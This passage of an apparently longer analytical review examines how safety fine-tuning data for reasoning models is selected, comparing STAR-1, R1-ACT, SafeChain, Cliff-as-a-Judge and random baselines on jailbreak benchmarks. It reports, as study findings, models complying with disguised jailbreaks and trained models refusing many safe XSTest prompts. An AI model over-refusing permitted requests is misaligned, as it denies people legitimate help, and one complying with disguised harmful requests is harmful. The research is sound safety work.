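A defender of STAR-1's filter could accept all this and still argue that it hardly matters, because a team choosing 1,000 records from 41,000 can lose thousands of good ones. The team only needs to keep bad records out, and a strict cut-off does that even if the judge's scores are erratic.

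The reply is partly right. Suppose 20% of the traces are truly flawless. The table shows three imaginary judges, each giving perfect scores to 5.8% of all records.

| Flawless traces passed | Flawed traces passed | Flawless share of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 86% |
| 17% | 3% | 59% |
| 5.8% | 5.8% | 20% |

The first judge rejects three-quarters of the flawless traces and still produces a good dataset. The second passes only two more flawed traces in every hundred than the first, yet about 40% of its selection is flawed. The third scores at random. The quality of the selection depends on how rarely the judge gives full marks to a flawed trace, and the size of the pool doesn't affect it. A larger pool helps only if the team uses it to raise the cut-off, and Wang and colleagues had already set theirs at the top of the scale.

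Keeping only records with the top score does not guarantee a strict filter. In *DKL* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B rated question-and-answer pairs about two books from 1 to 10, and only pairs rated 10 were kept. The judge gave a 10 to 69% of all pairs, including about 29% of those that people had marked as badly formed. GPT-4o gave top scores far less often on STAR-1's three scales, which suggests that it let fewer flawed records through, but without a human check the number is unknown.

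Random errors take little computation to reduce. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the least consistent judges, including GPT-4o, changed 3.1% to 5.7% of their verdicts when given the same question again. If a flawed trace has an independent 3% chance of a perfect score each time it is scored, it has less than a 0.1% chance of getting two in a row. Scoring only the 2,368 surviving traces a second time would have removed most of the flawed ones that passed by chance.

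Some evidence also suggests that a model can tolerate much arbitrariness in a judge's selections. Gondara and colleagues found that when 10% of the data was selected, the sets chosen with two different scoring formats had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.02, yet no format reliably produced a better model than another. They caution that their experiment could have missed small differences. They also used only one judge's scores to select the training data, so they didn't test the effect of a worse judge.

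A second round of scoring does not correct a judge model's systematic preferences. If the judge gives higher scores to apologies, or to traces that cite a single rule, it will do so again. A large pool makes this worse because it contains enough of these examples to fill the whole dataset.

The large pool could help correct the tilt towards obvious harm. With the invented pass rates used earlier, about 370 hard prompts would still get perfect scores. The team could therefore give hard prompts 300 of the 1,000 places, matching their 30% share of the pool, without accepting any lower scores. It would first need to label the prompts by difficulty.

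## Selecting prompts by how the target model responds

An alternative to selecting prompts by a judge model's scores is to choose prompts that the target model currently gets wrong. A perfect score means that the teacher handled a prompt well, but the target model may have nothing to learn from it.

Selecting prompts by the quality of their traces can give a different set than selecting them by how the target model responds. A blunt request for help threatening a witness may get a flawless trace, but a target model that already refuses such requests will learn little from it. The same request disguised as a scene in a novel may get a muddled trace and a low score, even if the target complies every time. A developer can combine the two standards by first finding prompts the target fails on, then keeping those with good traces.

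The target model may already handle a large share of a prompt pool safely. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 responses from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. For 2,607 of the prompts, none of the 64 responses was harmful. The distilled reasoning models are weaker on safety, so they would probably fail on more of these prompts. Wang and colleagues trained all five of their distilled models on the same thousand prompts, regardless of what each model already refused.

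### Cliff-as-a-Judge

Some reasoning models seem to recognize a harmful request while they think and then comply anyway. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, from October 2025, uses this pattern to select training examples, with a method called Cliff-as-a-Judge. It works in four steps:

1. The team trains a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the target model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes at each token. The training examples are refusals of AdvBench's harmful requests and normal answers to harmless chat prompts. For a hidden state *h*, the probe computes a refusal score σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *w* and *b* are learned and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.
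2. The target model writes a reasoning trace for each candidate prompt, and the probe gives a refusal score at every token.
3. In weakly aligned models, the score rises and levels off at a plateau about as high as in well-aligned models. It then drops sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which the team calls the refusal cliff.
4. The selection score is the absolute difference between the plateau's mean and the final refusal score. The team keeps the examples with the largest differences.

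The paper also gives a second definition, which uses the plateau's maximum and drops the absolute value. The choice can matter, as these invented scores show:

| What the target model does | Plateau | Final | Plateau minus final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the harm, then complies | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Recognizes the harm and refuses | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Is unsure, then refuses | 0.30 | 0.95 | −0.65 |
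| Misses the harm and complies | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the absolute value, the third prompt scores 0.65 and might be selected, although the model refused it. A bigger problem is that the method misses requests disguised well enough that the model doesn't detect the harm. In the last row, the model failed completely, but the score is close to zero under either definition.

The team has evidence that the cliff helps cause unsafe answers. It identified the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that lowered the refusal score most, and switching off 3% of the heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. If a model can already detect harm and only fails to act on it, a few examples might be enough to correct that failure.

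What the probe measures is less certain. All its examples of refusal came from harmful prompts, and all its examples of compliance came from harmless ones, so a high plateau could mean that the model has detected a dangerous subject, not that it intends to refuse. The team also trained the probe only on final tokens but applied it to the whole trace. This uncertainty may not matter much for choosing prompts, since a prompt is worth training on if the model detects the danger and complies anyway.

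#### What 700 examples achieved

The team fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, on selections from 40,000 WildJailbreak examples. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multi-subject exam.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, 8B / 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B / 7B | MMLU-Pro, 8B / 7B |
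|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 | 42.7 / 45.4 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 40.7 / 42.9 |
| 21,566 chosen by keyword rules | 1.0 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 2.4 | 40.8 / 43.4 |
| 5,616 chosen by Llama Guard | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 | 40.8 / 43.7 |
| 700 chosen by the cliff | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 41.7 / 44.7 |

The 700 examples are 1.75% of the full set. The paper's abstract gives the share as 1.7%, which is about right, but its introduction gives 1.3%, which would be 520 examples. The introduction also puts attack success below 5%, but only one of the four results in the table is that low.

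The paper calls the safety gains comparable to those from training on the full dataset. Averaged over the four results, attack success fell from 30.1% to 5.0% with 700 examples and to 1.6% with all 40,000. The small set achieved 88% of the full set's improvement, but three times as many attacks succeeded. The gap between the two sets was wider on WildJailbreak's disguised requests than on JailbreakBench's direct ones, as you would expect if the method misses prompts that fool the model completely.

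Reasoning ability suffered less with the small set. MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by an average of 0.9 points, compared with 2.3 for the full set, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, changed by less than a point for either model. The smaller loss may come entirely from shorter training rather than from which examples the team chose. At four examples per update, 700 examples make 175 updates and 40,000 make 10,000, so training on the small set gave the model much less opportunity to change.

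The table doesn't include a random selection of 700 examples, or keyword and Llama Guard selections cut to the same size, so it can't show whether selecting by the cliff gives better examples or whether any 700 would do about as well.

### Selecting by unsafe answers

A developer can also find a model's failures by reading its answers, as Tomar and colleagues (2025) did to build UnsafeChain. According to *Safety for Whom?*, the dataset provides corrective training, which is necessary because unsafe answers can't be used as training targets.

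*SafeChain*, by contrast, kept only prompts that had drawn no unsafe answers. In *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), the harmful-response rate of Qwen3-1.7B on StrongREJECT rose from 36.1% to 57.5% after training on the *SafeChain* data. The selection rule may not be the cause, because the data also includes harmless WildJailbreak prompts with compliant answers, which could have made the model more willing to comply in general.

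One unsafe answer is a noisy sign of difficulty. If a prompt draws harmful responses 10% of the time, a single sample will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Gupta and colleagues reduced this noise by measuring a harmful rate for each prompt:

harmful rate = harmful responses / 64

Three judge models voted on whether each response was safe. The team dropped prompts that drew only safe responses (a rate of 0), because training on them would add nothing, and prompts that drew only unsafe ones (a rate of 1), because the model had produced no safe response to use as the training answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 2,388 of the 5,000 prompts remained, and the team ranked them from hardest to easiest.

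Even the harder half contained many prompts that the model usually responded to safely. The cut-off for that half was a harmful response rate of about 9.4%, or six in 64. In the easier half, 39% of the prompts had led to only one harmful response in 64.

### Random selection as the baseline

A selection method is useful only if it beats the same number of prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Researchers who select preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, often include this baseline. For example, *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) compares its method for selecting safety data with random sampling.

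The thousand harmful prompts in the first training stage of TARS are nearly unselected, because Kim and colleagues removed only records with empty traces. They didn't compare this set with a curated thousand, so their results can't show what curation would have added. For the later reinforcement learning stage, they looked for failures using automated attacks, which concentrated on prompts to which the fine-tuned model was more vulnerable and supplied 800 prompts.

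#### The hardest half against a random half

In the most direct test, Gupta and colleagues trained each of two Llama chat models on either the hardest half of its eligible prompts or a random half. Each prompt had the same safe response in both conditions, so differences in answer quality couldn't explain the result. They repeated the test after mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The table shows results on WildJailbreak's test prompts, in percent.

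| Model | Training prompts | Successful attacks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 11.5 | 22.4 |
| 8B | Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 |
| 8B | Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 |
| 8B | Hardest half and harmless | 5.1 | 49.0 |
| 8B | Random half and harmless | 7.9 | 30.0 |
| 3B | None | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| 3B | Hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 |
| 3B | Random half | 0.9 | 91.4 |
| 3B | Hardest half and harmless | 3.4 | 66.2 |
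| 3B | Random half and harmless | 6.8 | 52.4 |

When the training prompts were all harmful, as in STAR-1, choosing the hardest ones made little difference to safety. Training on either the harder or the easier half brought attack success close to zero, which left little room for improvement.

With harmless prompts mixed in, training on the hardest half reduced successful attacks by about three points more than training on the random half. But it also made the models' refusal rate on harmless look-alikes 14 to 19 points higher. Models that had simply become quicker to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak would show the same pattern, so the results don't establish that hard prompts teach a model to recognize harm better. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier prompts in the random half may have taught finer distinctions.

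The two conditions also overlapped. A random half of a pool shares about half its prompts with the hardest half, so comparing the hardest and easiest halves might have shown larger effects. One model was trained on its prompts from hardest to easiest, while the other was trained on them in shuffled order. The models were also ordinary chat models with existing safety training, rather than distilled reasoning models with little of it.

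#### When selection beats chance, and when it loses

*Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) compared random, selected and full safety sets with a different goal, which was to keep a model safe after someone later fine-tunes it on partly harmful data. Its method learns a weight for each training example, favoring those that keep a model safe after a simulated step of harmful training. A rival method, TaskVary, picks the safety examples least similar to the later fine-tuning data.

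The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on safety data, fine-tuned it again on school mathematics problems with 0% to 30% harmful examples added, and measured how often its responses were unsafe.

| Safety data | Unsafe after training on BeaverTails | Unsafe after training on a refusal dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| Chosen by Pharmacist | 61.6% | 25.9% |
| Random | 65.1% | 29.5% |
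| Chosen by TaskVary | 76.7% | 29.3% |

Pharmacist matched the full set with about half the data (5,000 of 11,604 examples from BeaverTails and 2,500 of 5,018 from the refusal dataset). Random sets of the same size did only three to four points worse. TaskVary, a plausible rule for choosing examples, did far worse than random selection on BeaverTails.

Liu and colleagues also tested their selections with four other training methods designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. Pharmacist beat random selection with all four, by 1.1 to 3.5 points. With two of them, random selection also beat the full set. These experiments used thousands of short examples without reasoning traces, so Pharmacist's advantage might be larger or smaller in a thousand-example reasoning dataset.

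### The costs of choosing failures

Random selection takes almost no computation, while finding a model's failures can take more than training does. For each of their two models, Gupta and colleagues generated 320,000 responses and collected three verdicts on each to get about 1,200 harmful training prompts. Pharmacist took 3.87 hours to choose its examples and 1.29 hours to train on them, while training on the full set took 3.01 hours. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer needs to make the selection only once and can reuse the chosen data with other models, but they made a new selection for each of the other models they tested.

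Reusing a prompt set is especially doubtful when its prompts were selected based on one model's failures. A prompt that elicits a harmful response from a small Llama model may not do so from a larger Qwen model, and the target's weaknesses also change during training. STAR-1's judge scores don't depend on the target, so one published set can be used for many models, though it isn't tailored to any of them.

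Cliff-as-a-Judge needs less computation than repeated sampling because its probe is tiny and each prompt needs only one trace. But it requires access to the model's hidden states. Developers of open models have this access because they have the weights, but companies selling closed models don't give it to researchers.

#### Odd and mislabelled prompts

Searching for failures can also select mislabeled prompts. Suppose a pool wrongly labels a harmless question about poisons as harmful. The target may first detect a dangerous subject, then answer because the question is harmless. The probe's scores could then resemble a refusal cliff, and training would teach the model to refuse a question it had answered correctly. The team found no cliff on benign prompts, but borderline ones may behave differently. Selecting by answers is less prone to this error if the judge rates the response, because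 a harmless answer wouldn't count as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues compare the model's internal representations of the better and worse answers in each pair and favor pairs with a strong difference between them. Some pairs stand out only because they are noisy or unusual, so the method gives less weight to features that are atypical of the pair's source dataset.

Training on difficult examples can reduce a model's performance even when their labels are right. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked general preference data by how badly a model trained on half the data did on the other half. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters performed better when trained without the hardest 40% to 50% of examples. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so mislabelling was probably not the main cause, although a minority of the labels could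 still have been wrong. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the hardest examples were too difficult for the smaller models.

Gao and colleagues count an example as difficult if a model still gets it wrong after training on similar data, while Gupta and colleagues count those the model gets wrong before safety fine-tuning. A prompt that a model gets wrong before fine-tuning can still be easy to learn from. The best training prompts may be those the model fails now but can learn quickly, and neither a harmful rate nor a refusal cliff directly measures how quickly a model will learn.

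Leaving out the hardest prompts is also risky, and a developer can do it by accident when the target model writes its own training answers, because the model may never produce a safe answer to the prompts it handles worst. Lee and colleagues address this by telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. In *Safety for Whom?*, a single attempt with this kind of instruction still left 19.88% of about 40,000 political prompts without a usable refusal. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the share to 0.20%.

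Restoring such prompts can make over-refusal worse. In the same experiments, a Qwen3 model refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained without the failed prompts, and 25.2% when trained with those prompts paired with generic refusals. Both versions also trained on harmless SafeChain data. The failed prompts themselves may account for only part of the increase, because the datasets weren't perfectly matched and the generic refusals may have contributed.

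## The claim that a thousand examples are enough

Developers who fine-tune on a small curated dataset rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The model already knows which requests are harmful.
2. A few examples can make it act on that knowledge.
3. The choice of examples greatly affects the result.

If all three premises hold, a thousand carefully chosen examples should be enough. But the first two are hard to reconcile with the third. If a model needs only a reminder to refuse, almost any harmful prompt paired with a refusal might work, and a developer could skip most of the selection.

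The idea came from work outside safety, and Wang and colleagues cite three precedents. LIMA (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 curated examples and got results comparable to those of models trained on far more. LIMO (2025) used 817 mathematics examples and beat models trained on 100 times as much data, and s1 (2025) cut 59,000 reasoning problems down to 1,000. Wang and colleagues assumed that the same would be true of safety. Refusing a request is much easier than solving a competition problem, so it is more plausible that a small set is enough for safety, but also less obvious that the examples need to be carefully selected.

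### STAR-1's main results

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five of DeepSeek's distilled models. The table gives the percentages for average safety rates over their four safety tests and average accuracy over five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The last column is the safety rate of the ordinary chat model of the same family and size.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Chat model's safety |
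|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 85.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 88.0 |

Training raised safety by an average of 40.0 points and lowered reasoning by 1.1. It worked about equally well at every model size, removing 85% of the unsafe responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 88% from each of the others. Wang and colleagues describe a diminishing return because the safety gain shrank from 54.5 points for the smallest model to 27.7 for the largest, but the larger models had fewer unsafe responses to begin with.

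The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 74.1% to 100% on StrongREJECT, from 61.0% to 99.0% on JailbreakBench, from 80.0% to 91.6% on WildChat and from 58.4% to 93.6% on WildJailbreak. Its average is 8.1 points above the chat model's, and about three-quarters of that lead comes from WildJailbreak's disguised requests. The two models scored within two points of each other on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench.

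The reasoning averages are less precise than they look, as the results for the smallest and largest models show.

| Reasoning test | Questions | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,102 | 34.5 | 33.2 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 30.8 | 35.4 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
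| HumanEval | 164 | 47.6 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 90.9 |

Each test counts equally in the average, including AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. Both models solved two fewer of those problems after training, which lowered each average by 1.3 points. Without AIME, the small model's average would have risen by 0.2 points instead of falling by 1.2. STAR-1 therefore had no clear effect on reasoning in these experiments.

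### The comparison with SafeChain

Wang and colleagues support their claim that quality matters more than quantity by comparing STAR-1 with SafeChain. They trained two models on all 40,000 SafeChain records and on a random 1,000 of them. The table gives average safety rates.

| Model | No training | SafeChain, 1,000 | SafeChain, 40,000 | STAR-1, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 | 66.1 | 71.3 | 90.3 |
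| 7B | 45.4 | 67.1 | 70.6 | 93.3 |

Using 40 times as many SafeChain records added only 5.2 and 3.5 points. For the smaller model, almost all of the gain came from JailbreakBench's 100 prompts, and its scores on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak fell slightly. More SafeChain data therefore helped little, but more STAR-1 data might still have improved the results.

The gap between the two datasets could have several causes. SafeChain's prompts all come from WildJailbreak, while STAR-1's come from 18 collections. SafeChain also includes harmless prompts with compliant answers, and its traces don't cite a written policy. Records average 1,052 tokens in SafeChain and 359 in STAR-1, so equal numbers of records don't contain equal amounts of text.

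Wang and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning traces matter by removing them from STAR-1's records and keeping the same prompts and answers. Without the traces, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's safety rate after training fell from 90.3% to 54.1%, below the 66.1% it reached with a random thousand SafeChain records. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 93.3% to 79.2%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 94.6% to 89.5%. Three ordinary chat models did slightly better without the traces, so the benefit seems specific to models that already reason before answering.

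#### The same prompts with different traces

*R1-ACT*, a dataset of about a thousand examples, comes closer to separating the effect of the prompts from that of the traces. Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled roughly 900 harmful prompts from SafeChain and kept only the first sentence of each original trace. GPT-4o then added a one-sentence verdict on whether the request was harmful, and a fixed sentence ended the reasoning. The dataset also includes 100 harmless prompts with full answers.

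The next table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model complied with, averaged over StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak. Lower is safer.

| Model | No training | SafeChain, 1,000 | SafeChain, 40,000 | STAR-1 | R1-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.6 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 22.7 | 9.7 |
| 7B | 79.1 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 22.3 | 17.1 |
| 8B | 79.4 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 17.5 | 9.8 |
| 14B | 75.1 | 74.3 | 72.9 | 18.7 | 11.1 |

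R1-ACT and the SafeChain sample took their harmful prompts from the same source, yet models trained on R1-ACT complied with harmful requests between a quarter and a seventh as often. R1-ACT also beat STAR-1 at every size without a selection process like STAR-1's. SafeChain's prompts had passed a filter that favored requests a model already handled safely, so they were probably not especially hard. These results are strong evidence that the text a model learns to write matters more than which harmful prompts go with it. The comparison with SafeChain isn't clean, though, because R1-ACT also has a smaller share of harmless prompts.

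The results also depend on the scoring. On WildJailbreak, Wang and colleagues judged 87.6% of responses from the 7-billion-parameter model trained on STAR-1 to be safe, while In and colleagues found that the model complied with 51.2% of the jailbreaks. Both figures can be right if many responses complied with the disguised request but contained nothing a safety classifier would flag. Someone who wants the model to refuse harmful requests would consider it much less reliable than its safety rate suggests.

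### Does the model already know?

The first premise has some direct support from a test by In and colleagues, who gave two distilled models and two ordinary chat models 100 WildJailbreak prompts, half of them harmful. They asked each model whether the prompt had harmful intent. They also gave it an unfinished verdict and compared the probabilities of "harmful" and "benign" as the next word. The distilled models distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones about as well as the chat models did, although they complied with far more harmful requests.

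The team then told the models to decide whether a request was harmful before responding to it. Average compliance with harmful requests on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak fell from 80.2% to 54.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 82.7% to 51.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The instruction didn't explain what counts as harmful, so the improvement must have come from something the models already knew. They still complied with more than half of the harmful requests, either because their knowledge had gaps or because the instruction was too weak to make them use it.

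*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and off, using AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions whose answers are scored from 0 (harmful) to 1 (harmless). On questions about deception, the model scored 0.90 when it answered immediately and 0.71 when it reasoned first. The weights are the same in both modes, so at least some of the unsafe answers result from how the model reasons rather than from a lack of knowledge.

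However, a model needs to know more than how to recognize a harmful request. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected distilled models' answers to WildJailbreak prompts, labeled them with Llama Guard, and asked the models to judge the same answers against written safety rules. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning steadily reduced successful attacks, but the 8-billion-parameter model got worse at judging answers at each stage, and the 7-billion-parameter model stayed close to random guessing.

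A model can refuse a bomb-making request without knowing which chemical details would be dangerous. But it needs that knowledge to give a safe partial answer, or to notice that a disguised request has led it to write something harmful. The first premise is therefore more plausible for requests the model should simply refuse than for borderline ones, where it has to decide how much to say.

### Ten examples instead of a thousand

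*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (February 2026) tests the argument most directly. It fine-tunes s1.1-7B, a reasoning model from the s1 project, on STAR-1, R1-ACT and DirectRefusal, and then on ten examples from each. DirectRefusal has 1,000 examples adapted from BeaverTails, and every trace is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!"

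The average in the table covers the three safety tests to its left. The BeaverTails column is the percentage of harmful responses, so lower is better. The XSTest score measures how often the model doesn't refuse safe prompts, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Examples | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Average safety | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 48.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 | 100.0 |
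| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.6 | 98.4 | 17.1 | 49.2 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 3.1 | 30.2 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 1.2 | 49.8 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 96.0 | 87.9 | 85.6 | 89.8 | 5.7 | 51.8 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 40.0 | 81.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 93.0 | 75.4 | 96.8 | 88.4 | 28.8 | 43.8 |

(The paper prints 89.3 as the average for ten DirectRefusal examples, but the three scores average 89.8.)

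Ten STAR-1 examples raised average safety by 59.9 points, and the other 990 added 0.2. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what is wrong with fraud, stalking and explosives, so it must have learned most of this earlier. The result fits the first two premises very well, and STAR-1 concludes that safety training may mainly activate existing knowledge.

The choice of model may have made this easier. The s1 team built s1.1-7B from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which had an average safety rate of 82.8% on the same three tests. Training on reasoning problems had reduced that rate to 38.3%, so the ten examples may have restored safe behavior that the model had recently lost. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, started from a mathematics model. Lee and colleagues warn that their own method, which also relies on latent safety knowledge, may not work on models without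 earlier safety training.

#### What the ten examples say about selection

Of the three teams, one cut half a million prompts to a thousand in several stages, another drew its harmful prompts at random, and the third attached one sentence to every request. At full size, the three datasets reached 98.4%, 98.4% and 99.5%, so careful selection had no visible advantage on these tests.

That weakens the third premise, unless the tests are too easy to show differences between the datasets, as the other two columns suggest. With about a thousand examples each, the XSTest scores ranged from 49.2 to 81.2, and harmful responses on BeaverTails ranged from 1.2% to 40.0%. The team doesn't explain R1-ACT's poor result on BeaverTails, where it used a different classifier. Whatever the reason, the three datasets produced models that behave quite differently despite similar scores on the usual safety average.

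At this size, STAR-1's ten examples produced a safety average more than eight points above the others', and a StrongREJECT score more than 20 points above R1-ACT's. This is weak evidence that STAR-1's individual records are better, because the team reports only one draw of ten from each dataset, and another draw might have produced a different order. STAR-1's traces also differ from the others' in length and style, so its prompts may have had little to do with the result.

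The ten STAR-1 examples had also been carefully selected. They came from the final thousand, so each had survived deduplication, received perfect scores from GPT-4o and passed the balancing stage. The experiment shows that a developer can discard 99% of a curated set with little effect on measured safety, but not whether ten records from the 41,000 that Wang and colleagues started from would have done as well. Training on several random samples of ten from each set would answer that question and take very little computation.

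#### Over-refusal

The ten-example model was much less useful than one would guess from its safety rate. Its XSTest score fell from 100 before training to 30.2, meaning it refused most of the safe prompts. Training on the full STAR-1 set gave a score of 49.2, so the other 990 examples added 19 points, even though they had seemed redundant on the safety average. They may have helped the model distinguish safe requests from harmful ones, though 49.2 is still a poor score.

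R1-ACT showed an even larger difference, scoring 43.8 with ten examples and 81.2 with the full set. This was specifically because all ten examples were harmful, while the full set includes 100 harmless ones. When In and colleagues removed those 100 in their own experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 69.6% to 22.4%. DirectRefusal's score hardly changed with the number of examples, perhaps because they all teach the model the same sentence.

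The training settings probably contributed too. The team's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, was five times higher than Wang and colleagues'. If the team kept its usual five passes through the data, the ten-example model made at most 50 updates, so large steps may have been necessary to change its behavior at all. Training with a lower learning rate might have required more examples and caused less over-refusal.

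### The cost to reasoning

The same study found a much larger drop in reasoning performance than Wang and colleagues did. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. For the last column, the target model first reworded the traces and answers in its own style, as *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* proposes.

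| Dataset | Original text | Reworded by the target model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |

Training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17.1 points, compared with an average drop of 1.1 in the original experiments. That left the model only half a point above the chat model it came from (40.2). The comparison is rough because the team limited each response to 5,000 tokens. That limit may have cut off some long reasoning, since even before training on STAR-1, s1.1-7B scored only half as high as the chat model on MMLU-Pro.

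Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the team increased the DirectRefusal data from 100 to 600 examples. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because accuracy was 29.0% in a second experiment with 600 original examples. The wording of the examples also mattered. With the total held at 600, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the team replaced the original text with text that the target model had reworded.

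These figures give a separate reason to keep datasets small, since a thousand examples can damage a model's reasoning more than a hundred do, even if they make it no safer. But the number of passes over the data stayed the same, so more examples also meant more updates, and the longer training may have caused the damage. The team doesn't report reasoning scores for its ten-example models, which would have been the most interesting case.

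Accuracy doesn't always fall so steeply. When In and colleagues tested STAR-1 on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell only from 72.6% to 71.2%. Across seven models, Lee and colleagues found changes ranging from a 3.3-point loss to a 2.5-point gain.

A gentle training method can also fail to improve safety. *Distribution-Grounded Refinement* trained s1.1-7B on the thousand refusals in DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a memory-saving technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added ones. Reasoning was unharmed at 58.0%, but average safety stayed at 38.3%. When the target model reworded the same examples, safety rose to 98.7% and reasoning to 59.2%, so the phrasing determined whether a thousand refusals were enough here.

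### When more data helped

Guard models, which screen other models' prompts and responses, needed more than a thousand examples. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model to reason about whether a prompt or response was harmful. It used random subsets of WildGuardMix, four at each size from 500 to 5,000 examples. The table gives the average F1 score.

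| Training examples | Passes over the data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.774 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.840 |
| Full set | 5 | 0.841 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.828 |

Training on a thousand examples for five passes barely improved on the untrained model, and training on 500 made it worse. Scores rose until about 5,000 examples and then leveled off. A guard model may need more examples partly because its task is harder than just refusing. It must also recognize harmless text, and its F1 score drops if it flags too much of it, while a model judged on safety rate can score well by refusing everything.

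The last row shows that most of the apparent benefit of more examples came from longer training. That model made 50 passes over 500 examples, which is as much training as five passes over 5,000. It scored 0.828, which closes nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the scores for 500 and 5,000 examples. The remaining gap of 0.012 is smaller than the standard deviation between random draws of 500 examples (0.016).

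Across repeated random draws of 1,000 examples, the standard deviation was only 0.003, so it hardly mattered which thousand the team used. A deliberately chosen thousand could still do better than any of them. Sreedhar and colleagues tried one kind of deliberate selection when they retrained the full-data model with extra copies of the examples that were difficult for it, and F1 rose from 0.841 to 0.848.

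### Other models and training methods

Wang and colleagues tested STAR-1 on reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the same model that wrote STAR-1's traces. Jia and colleagues found much smaller gains for models from other families. STAR-1 raised a distilled 7-billion-parameter model's AttaQ score from 0.37 to 0.76, but Qwen3-8B's only from 0.73 to 0.78. IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny gained 0.02. Granite started above the distilled model and finished below it, so it still had room to improve.

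Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the data matched the model. STAR-1's text was more predictable to the distilled model than to Granite, which suggests Granite had to learn an unfamiliar way of writing along with the safety behavior. AttaQ isn't a fully independent test, since it is one of STAR-1's 18 source collections, but any overlap should have helped Granite too.

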